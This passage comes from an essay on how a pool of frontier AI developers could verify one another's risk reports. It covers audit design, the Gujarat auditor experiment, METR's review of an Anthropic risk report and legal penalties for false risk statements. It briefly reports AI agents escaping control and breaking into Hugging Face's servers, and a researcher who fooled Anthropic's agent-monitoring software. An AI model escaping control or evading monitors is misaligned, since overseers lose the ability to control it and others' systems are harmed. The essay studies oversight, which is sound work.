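Clarke's rule fails when A can change the decision by misreporting its evidence. The payments that would fix this are too large to collect, but a pool can instead send auditors to check what A reports. Checking everything would be slow and expensive, so the pool has to choose what to check.

*Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) works out how to choose between two options when the people with the information care which one is chosen and nobody can pay them to be honest. The best rule is to check only the claims that change the decision.

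### Checking only the decisive claims

Under this rule, each member either casts a plain vote or makes a specific claim about what it knows. A plain vote has a default weight, and a strong claim counts for more, minus the cost of checking it. The decision maker adds up the weights and checks any decisive claim, meaning one where the decision would have gone the other way if the member had only voted. If a check shows that a member lied, the decision goes against that member.

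In the running example, the group delays A's release if the three risk figures add up to more than 15%. Suppose the pool counts A's figure as 8% unless A claims less, and B's and C's as 4% each unless they claim more. Suppose also that a check is as bad for the pool as half a percentage point of risk, so the pool adds half a point to A's claims and subtracts half a point from B's and C's. B's honest estimate is 4%, but claiming it would count as 3.5%, less than the 4% counted without a claim, so B only votes.

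| Situation | Claims from A, B and C | Figures counted | Total | Claim checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6, none, 7 | 6.5, 4, 6.5 | 17 | C's | Delay |
| A understates | 3.9, none, 7 | 4.4, 4, 6.5 | 14.9 | A's | Delay, because the check exposes A |
| Safer model, everyone honest | 3, none, none | 3.5, 4, 4 | 11.5 | A's | Release |
| Safer model, B exaggerates | 3, 10, none | 3.5, 9.5, 4 | 17 | B's | Release, because the check exposes B |
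| Safer model, B and C exaggerate | 3, 10, 10 | 3.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 22.5 | None | Delay |

A gains nothing by claiming 3.9%, because a lie helps A only if it changes the decision, and the pool checks every claim that would change it. The penalty is only the delay that A would have faced if it had been honest, so the pool doesn't need the power to fine anyone.

Honesty is each developer's best choice as long as the others are honest. In the last row, two developers lie. Either false claim alone would be enough for a delay, so neither is decisive and the pool checks neither. Erlanson and Kleiner give a similar example. B and C could exploit Clarke's rule in the same way, and in a pool of direct competitors they probably would.

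One defence is to check an extra claim at random. If the pool checked B's claim of 10%, found that B really believed 2%, and went back to counting B at 4%, the total would fall to 17%. C's claim would then be decisive, so the pool would check that too and release the model.

The rule also depends on the auditor reliably detecting false claims. Suppose the auditor had only a 60% chance of detecting that A's 3.9% was false. A would then have a 40% chance of a $400 million release and would lose nothing if caught. Erlanson and Kleiner's remedy is to check some claims that aren't decisive, so that a liar risks losing a decision it would have won anyway. The pool must also limit how much a claim can raise a developer's chance of getting its way. With 60% detection, that chance can be at most 2.5 times what it would be with a plain vote, so if plain voters get their way 20% of the time, the limit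 is 50%.

The rule works better for reported findings than for reported probabilities, because an auditor may find no record of what A's staff actually believed. The pool must also keep paying for checks that never catch anyone if the rule works, and members looking for savings may well suggest cutting them.

### Evidence from factories in Gujarat

Auditors can have reasons to misreport too. The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four parts:

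1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund.
3. Independent engineers re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, up to 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and down to 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

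Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Many false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

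The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. About six months after the last audits, the factories' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, and the dirtiest factories had improved the most. Those factories risked the most from an honest audit, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got the whole package. It can rule out that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. Duflo and colleagues also have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, but it comes from comparing the two years, not from random assignment.

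They expect random assignment, a flat fee and re-checks to work best together. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business, and occasional re-checks might not be enough to deter auditors from seeking one. Without re-checks, auditors could accept a bribe on top of a generous flat fee. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

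An AI pool could copy most of this. Developers could pay into a common fund, the pool could choose evaluators at random, and a second team could rerun a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. But Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms and hundreds of similar factories. A pool with half a dozen developers and a few qualified evaluators would learn much more slowly which evaluators were lenient.

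### What an AI audit must reach

An AI developer's risks are harder to locate than pollution, which an engineer can measure at a pipe or chimney. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead people about the company. The company may be running a more dangerous model internally or have loosened a safeguard since the test. Outsiders might also be able to steal the model from a poorly protected server and run it without safeguards.

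An auditor therefore needs to see the company's other models, how it uses its computing power, and who decides what to release. Records of computing use are especially useful because they can reveal a large training run that the company didn't report. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it accepts without checking.

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Deception by the company |
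|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | Unlikely to detect |
| 2 | Months or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, staff interviews, unredacted safety arguments | Unlikely to detect |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to the models, and authority to examine any concern | Aims to address |
| 4 | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Can rule out significant deception |

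They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Levels 1 and 2 are better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate shading, which is a serious problem for a pool. Suppose 20% of developers shade their reports, and 80% of those pass a level 1 audit, compared with 95% of honest developers. A pass would then lower the chance that a developer is shading from 20% to only 17%.

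Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. They also propose standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They are less definite about who should pay, but call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may gain from more demand for audits, though they would also lose some freedom under these rules.

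The law may soon require some of this access. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a US House proposal to make frontier developers host embedded evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change a company's behaviour. Someone must also be able to make the company fix what the testers find. The results from Gujarat support her, since factories there cut their pollution under a regulator that could close them.

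### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

An audit can find that a company reached the right conclusion on poor evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research and development as "very low". The worry was that AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or help AI systems that have dangerous goals. Anthropic argued that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't fully automate research in important fields.

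Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this survey. Its main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

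Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

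The survey's wording leaned the same way. The survey was presented as a main input for "ruling out" a higher danger level, and its main question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could dangerously accelerate research without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

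METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and said that METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

METR graded each of Anthropic's main claims separately on the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and how far METR agreed with the claim. If METR had given only its verdict of "very low" risk, a pool relying on it would have missed the problems with the evidence. A pool should ask its auditors for the same separate grades, because weak methods that happened to give the right answer for one model may give the wrong answer for the next.

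Anthropic was expected to correct the survey result and to add that the question had specified only "modest" improvements. METR (2026) therefore published two reviews on 8 May, one of the original report and one that accounted for the expected corrections. The second dropped the complaint about the missing answer but kept the overall judgement. By then, nine weeks had passed since METR officially began work, and Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which neither review covered. A pool that must decide before a release would need an audit to start much earlier.

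METR could criticise the survey in this detail only because Anthropic gave it the questions and described the follow-up, neither of which was in the published report. Most of the flaws made the model look less capable, but that doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead, because employees who expect a reassuring result can easily write a survey that unintentionally produces one.

### Staff who can speak to auditors

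An auditor who sees only documents has to know which ones to ask for. Employees can point out a test the company dropped, a result that changed after a meeting, or a model nobody listed. LIBOR investigators, for example, got their most damaging evidence from employees' messages.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how uncertain the rules for such conversations can be. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published its findings in late August. By 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

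ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

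OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees. Someone who doesn't know what they're allowed to disclose may decide it is safest to tell an auditor as little as possible.

That caution would make shading much easier. Suppose ten employees know that their company left a bad result out of its report, and each has an independent 20% chance of telling an auditor who asks. The auditor has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If fear of dismissal lowers each employee's chance to 2%, the auditor's chance falls to 18%. A company that expects its staff to talk also has more reason to report the result itself.

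Before an audit begins, the pool could sign an agreement with each developer that lists what staff may discuss, lets them meet auditors without a manager present, and refers disputes about confidentiality to someone outside the company. Developers have secrets to protect, including details of unpatched flaws, so staff can't be free to discuss everything. But an employee who follows the written rules should not have to guess whether a conversation will get them fired. Whistleblower laws may add some protection.

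### Signs of a weak audit

A company that can block publication can make audit results look better than they are. If half of all audits are critical and companies suppress half of the critical ones, two-thirds of published audits will be favourable. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's review and a right to redact sensitive information. It used neither, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants to limit companies to redactions in future, and its four-company Frontier Risk Report already went ahead without a veto.

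Narrow scope is harder to notice, because everything in the audit may be true. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's report and made clear that it did not examine the sections on chemical and biological weapons. A reader who knew only that "METR reviewed the report" could easily assume the review covered more. Scope is also in dispute in the Hugging Face case. In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that the company may have limited the independent investigation and that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. An auditor should list what it asked to see and didn't get.

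An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be gentle, even if the company offers only access and no money. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, beginning with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But the relationship also has advantages. METR drew on unpublished information from an earlier review when it examined the February report, and it continued to work with Anthropic after criticising it. The relationship may also have helped a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches for misbehaving agents, and who disabled or fooled it with modest effort (METR, 2026).

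Forcing companies to change auditors doesn't by itself prevent false reports. Gujarat barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, yet more than a quarter of audits still contained false reports of compliance. A pool could keep an experienced auditor and pay a different one, chosen at random, to repeat part of the work.

Who can request an audit also matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not used it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In a pool, B and C should be able to trigger an audit of A, with a yearly limit so that they can't delay every launch.

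### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

The fees are a fairly weak objection to auditing a frontier release. A $10 million audit would use up 2.5% of A's $400 million gain. Delay could cost far more. If waiting cost A $5 million a day, a nine-week audit would cost it $315 million. Auditors can save time by examining a developer's records and security throughout the year, leaving only the new model's tests for the weeks before launch. Checking only decisive claims would save more time.

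The need for secrecy is a better objection, since an auditor with deep access could leak research methods or instructions for an attack. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their systems. A developer can let a few auditors read the most sensitive documents on its premises without taking copies.

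Rivals don't need to see everything the auditors see. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers send details of their training methods only to governments, and share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and each other. Only developers that contributed information would receive any. This rule would encourage developers to join, but a developer could get in with a misleading report, so the pool would still need audits.

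The shortage of qualified auditors is the hardest problem to solve quickly. Few people understand frontier models well enough to notice a misleading test, and developers can usually pay them more than auditors can. Rules that restrict moves between developers and auditors make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms combine specialists from several organisations and automate routine checks. This would help auditors rerun tests, but would probably help them less in judging whether a company asked its staff the right question.

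Until there are enough auditors, the pool can give less weight to claims that nobody has checked. If no qualified auditor is available to check A's claim of 3.9%, the pool can assign A the default 8% and delay the release. A would then have a good reason to help pay for training more auditors.

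## Setting legal penalties for false statements about risk

An audit that exposes a false report usually costs the developer only the decision it was trying to win. That isn't much of a deterrent if auditors miss a lot of lies. A legal penalty can add to the cost, and it makes lying unprofitable if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from lying.

Developer A gains $400 million if a false report gets its model released. If the developer has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to make the false report unprofitable on average.

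The necessary penalty depends on the chance that A actually pays it, which may be lower than the chance that auditors notice a false report. If auditors notice 20% of false reports but prosecutors can prove only a quarter of those cases, A has a 5% chance of paying, and the penalty must exceed $8 billion. Forcing A to withdraw the model reduces the necessary penalty surprisingly little. With a 20% chance of paying, if A has already earned half of the $400 million when it is caught, a forced withdrawal lowers the necessary penalty only from $2 billion to $1.8 billion.

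### What California's law prohibits

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

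- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

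SB 53 bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their own frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they do. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement isn't exempt.

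Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. This is perhaps the closest American law comes to a compulsory pool, since one office receives summaries from several rivals. But SB 53 doesn't require the office to combine them or base any decision on them.

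California's SB 53 gives employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents the right to report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If a report contributed to a company's decision to punish one of these employees, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. Others have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't list outside auditors as recipients of protected reports, so an employee who tells one about a missing test result can't count on its protection.

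The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Even if A were certain to be caught, a single $1 million penalty would leave it with $399 million. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, but penalties totaling $2 billion would require at least 2,000 of them. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, although the ban covers all frontier developers.

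### How the penalty shrank

An earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million. It also required independent audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators cut the maximum to $1 million before the final vote, and a later California Legislature analysis lists the audit requirement among the provisions they removed. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell reports that the tech industry had lobbied against the bill.

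Losing the audits probably did more harm than cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. With a 20% chance of being caught, the original maximum would have deterred lies worth up to $2 million, and the final one deters lies worth up to $200,000. Neither amount is near A's stake. But regular audits could have produced evidence for use under other laws with larger penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that without audits, enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

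### Enforcement up to December 2026

No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 so far. The law's first public test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI's own framework therefore required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, and that OpenAI didn't seem to have them in place.

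OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for that ability. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The dispute shows a weakness in holding companies to frameworks they write themselves, because vague wording gives a company a defence.

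According to the state, SB 53 also did not require a report of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, because the attack did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

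California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, after opening a formal investigation and serving a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance law on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, although the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for a response but did not report one in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

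The complaint is mainly about facts, such as whether anyone was watching the agents. A court can check those facts against logs and staff records much more easily than it can check a probability.

Older consumer laws can also produce larger total penalties than SB 53, because a court may count a violation for each customer a company misled. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in a separate case, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At those maximum rates, a $2 billion penalty would require 800,000 violations in California or 200,000 in Florida. A court could conceivably count that many for a false claim made to millions of customers, but not for a false report that only B and C read.

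### New York, the European Union and Washington

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply to inaccurate information as well as failures to report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state's financial regulator will be able to write and enforce rules under the act. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

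The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For misleading answers to national authorities, the maximum is 1% or €7.5 million.

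The table shows the largest penalty for one false statement by a developer with $50 billion in revenue, and how likely detection must be for that penalty to outweigh A's $400 million gain.

| Law | Penalties available from | Largest penalty | Chance of being caught needed to deter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | 1 January 2027 | $3 million | Impossible |
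| EU AI Act, answers to national authorities | 2 August 2025 | $500 million | 80% |
| EU AI Act, answers to the Commission | 2 August 2026 | $1.5 billion | 27% |

With a 20% chance of being caught, even the Commission's maximum fine leaves A with an expected profit of $100 million from lying. Basing fines on the previous year's revenue also favours fast-growing companies. If the developer's revenue was only $15 billion last year, the maximum falls to $450 million. But the Commission doesn't have to prove a deliberate lie, because negligence is enough. It can also demand documents and evaluate the model, which should make detection more likely.

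Congress could still override the American state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but an order can't repeal a state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June. A Senate draft from September, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would also override state AI laws, but it would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither had become law by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, though she thinks a federal standard is possible.

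### Why a probability is hard to prosecute

Neither a safe release nor a catastrophe would reveal whether A's 3.9% was a lie. A prosecutor would have to show that A didn't believe its own figure, the same problem that led courts to overturn the LIBOR convictions. Proving this is even harder with a company, because a company's belief isn't well defined. Suppose ten of A's evaluators have estimates ranging from 2% to 9%, with an average of 6%, and the chief executive sincerely prefers the estimate of an optimistic colleague. A could argue that 3.9% was its honest official view. A message from the chief executive asking for "something under four" would be strong evidence against that claim, but executives who know the law will avoid writing such messages.

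A pool can make prosecution easier by asking for facts about each estimate. For example, each developer could state the lowest and highest figures its evaluators gave, how many test runs the estimate relied on, and who changed it after the evaluators finished. If A falsely reports that none of its evaluators gave a figure above 5%, an investigator can prove the lie with a spreadsheet that records a higher one.

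### When an opinion is misleading

Under American law, a speaker can be held liable for some statements of opinion. The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors before a share sale that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and investors sued.

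The court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can be false if the speaker doesn't hold it or if it includes a false fact. An opinion can also mislead if the speaker omits important facts about how they formed it, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company might mislead investors if it declares its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer. However, the company doesn't have to mention every fact that weighs against its opinion, because people expect an opinion to involve weighing conflicting evidence.

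Applied to A's statement that it believes the risk is 3.9%, the ruling would probably work out as follows.

| What investigators find | Is the statement false or misleading? |
|---|---|
| A's executives privately believed 6% | Yes, because A didn't hold the opinion |
| A said the figure was based on 200 test runs, but it did 20 | Yes, because the number of runs is a fact |
| A never tested the version it planned to release | Probably, because readers would assume that it had |
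| Every evaluator put the risk above 5%, and A kept quiet about it | Probably, because readers would assume that its experts broadly agreed |
| One evaluator in ten put the risk at 9% | Probably not |
| A tested carefully and was sincere, but a catastrophe followed | No |

*Omnicare* interprets federal securities law, so a California court wouldn't have to follow it in a case under SB 53, though it might find the reasoning useful. SB 53 could turn out to be stricter, because it excuses a misleading figure only if the figure was both sincere and reasonable. Under *Omnicare*, a sincere figure that rests on poor reasoning may be lawful if the company is open about how it arrived at the figure.

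The court also warned that these omission cases are hard to bring. Investors have to identify particular facts about what a company did or didn't do, or knew or didn't know, and can't just allege that it had a poor basis for its opinion. For an AI developer, those facts would mostly be in test logs and internal messages, so the law is most useful when auditors or employees have already found them.

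### What securities law adds

Securities law matters most for developers that are publicly listed or preparing to list. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, and under Section 11 of the Securities Act investors can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits required information. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Rule 10b-5 covers false statements connected with any purchase or sale of shares, including a private funding round, but it requires proof of intent or, in most courts, recklessness.

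Securities cases can involve much larger sums than SB 53's penalties. If a developer worth $500 billion lost 5% of its value when the public learned that it had hidden a dangerous test result, shareholders would lose $25 billion on paper, and a settlement for 2% of that loss would cost the company $500 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million, which would be at least $50 million if it collected $500 million. A reward of that size could raise the chance of detection far more than SB 53's whistleblower protections, which offer employees no money for coming forward.

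A federal safe harbour protects many forecasts and other forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings. It doesn't cover initial public offerings, so a developer has more reason to be careful about its risk estimates when it is about to list.

But these laws protect investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. If a 6% risk of catastrophe falls mostly on people outside the company, and the release is worth $400 million to A after subtracting A's own expected losses, shareholders may be better off because A lied. They would have little to sue about unless the lie came out and the share price fell.

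### Whether liability teaches developers to say nothing

A common objection to penalties for false statements is that they make silence the safest choice. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that AI companies have an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk because their statements might be judged misleading. Suppose a voluntary warning would bring a developer $200,000 worth of goodwill, but its lawyers see a 1% chance that it leads to a case costing $30 million. The expected legal cost is $300,000, so the developer says nothing even if the warning is true.

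Securities law has a similar bias. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't violate Rule 10b-5(b), which bars false and misleading statements, merely by staying silent. An omission violates the rule only if it makes something the company said misleading.

There is little sign so far that SB 53 has made company leaders more cautious in public. Amodei published his warning about agents taking over the internet eight months after the law took effect, and other chief executives endorsed his call for slower development. However, the law's maximum penalty of $1 million is too small to worry companies of this size, so their behaviour is little evidence of how they would respond to a $2 billion penalty. Silence would also be hard to notice where it matters more, such as when an evaluator's blog post goes unpublished because the legal department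 never approved it.

The usual reply is that a duty to report prevents developers from staying silent, and SB 53 imposes part of such a duty. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If it redacts a published document, it must describe the kind of information it removed, justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, which lets an investigator check the redaction later.

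The reply is right about anything clearly on the list of required reports, but it is weaker elsewhere. A developer that owes the state a summary of "any assessment" can do fewer assessments if its framework allows it. The duty to report incidents did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The maximum penalty is also the same for failing to report as for lying, and omissions are usually harder to detect, so a developer with a bad result may prefer to leave it out. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) includes better reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California still needs to make.

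A sensible compromise is to reserve the heaviest penalties for misreporting facts that developers must disclose, such as test results and incidents, and to be lenient about voluntary warnings and honest estimates. If developer A has to submit the results of 50 specified test runs, a large penalty for falsifying them gives it no reason to stay silent, because silence would also be a violation. The same penalty on its risk estimate of 3.9% would mostly lead it to give a range of 0% to 20% instead.

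### Statements made only to a private pool

SB 53's ban isn't limited to public statements, so its wording appears to cover a false report that A sends only to B and C. No court has tested this. A's lawyers could argue that the law's purpose is to inform the government and the public, and that the ban should be read with that purpose in mind. The Attorney General would also have to find out about the report, and a private pool has no duty to send its files to the state.

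SB 53's ban covers only what a developer says about its own models and management of risk. If B tells the pool that A's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but believes the risk is 2%, B hasn't broken the ban. SB 53 therefore discourages developers from understating their own risk but not from exaggerating a rival's. A could perhaps sue B for disparaging its product, but it would generally have to prove that B made a false statement of fact and that the statement cost A money.

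The EU's fines for misleading information apply to what a company tells the authorities. If the Commission requested a copy of A's report to the pool and A supplied an altered one, that could be a violation. If A had misled only its rivals, the fine wouldn't obviously apply. Securities law is unlikely to help either, unless A repeats the figure to investors.

The pool's members could instead agree to penalties by contract. But American courts often refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is far larger than the likely harm, and B and C might struggle to show that A's lie cost them $2 billion, because they lose only $350 million between them from the release. A penalty of $350 million could not deter A, because the chance of A being caught and made to pay would have to be above 114%.

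Bringing the reports under public law would be more effective. Members could agree to file a copy of every report with a federal agency, or an agency could run the pool. Under a general federal law, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the executive branch can go to prison for up to five years. If a named executive has to sign the report, the penalty also falls on someone who won't personally receive the $400 million. An executive whose shares would rise by $2 million might well decide that the gain isn't worth a 20% chance of prison. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the statement was knowingly false, so the executive should sign for the test records and the evaluators' range of estimates as well as the company's final figure.
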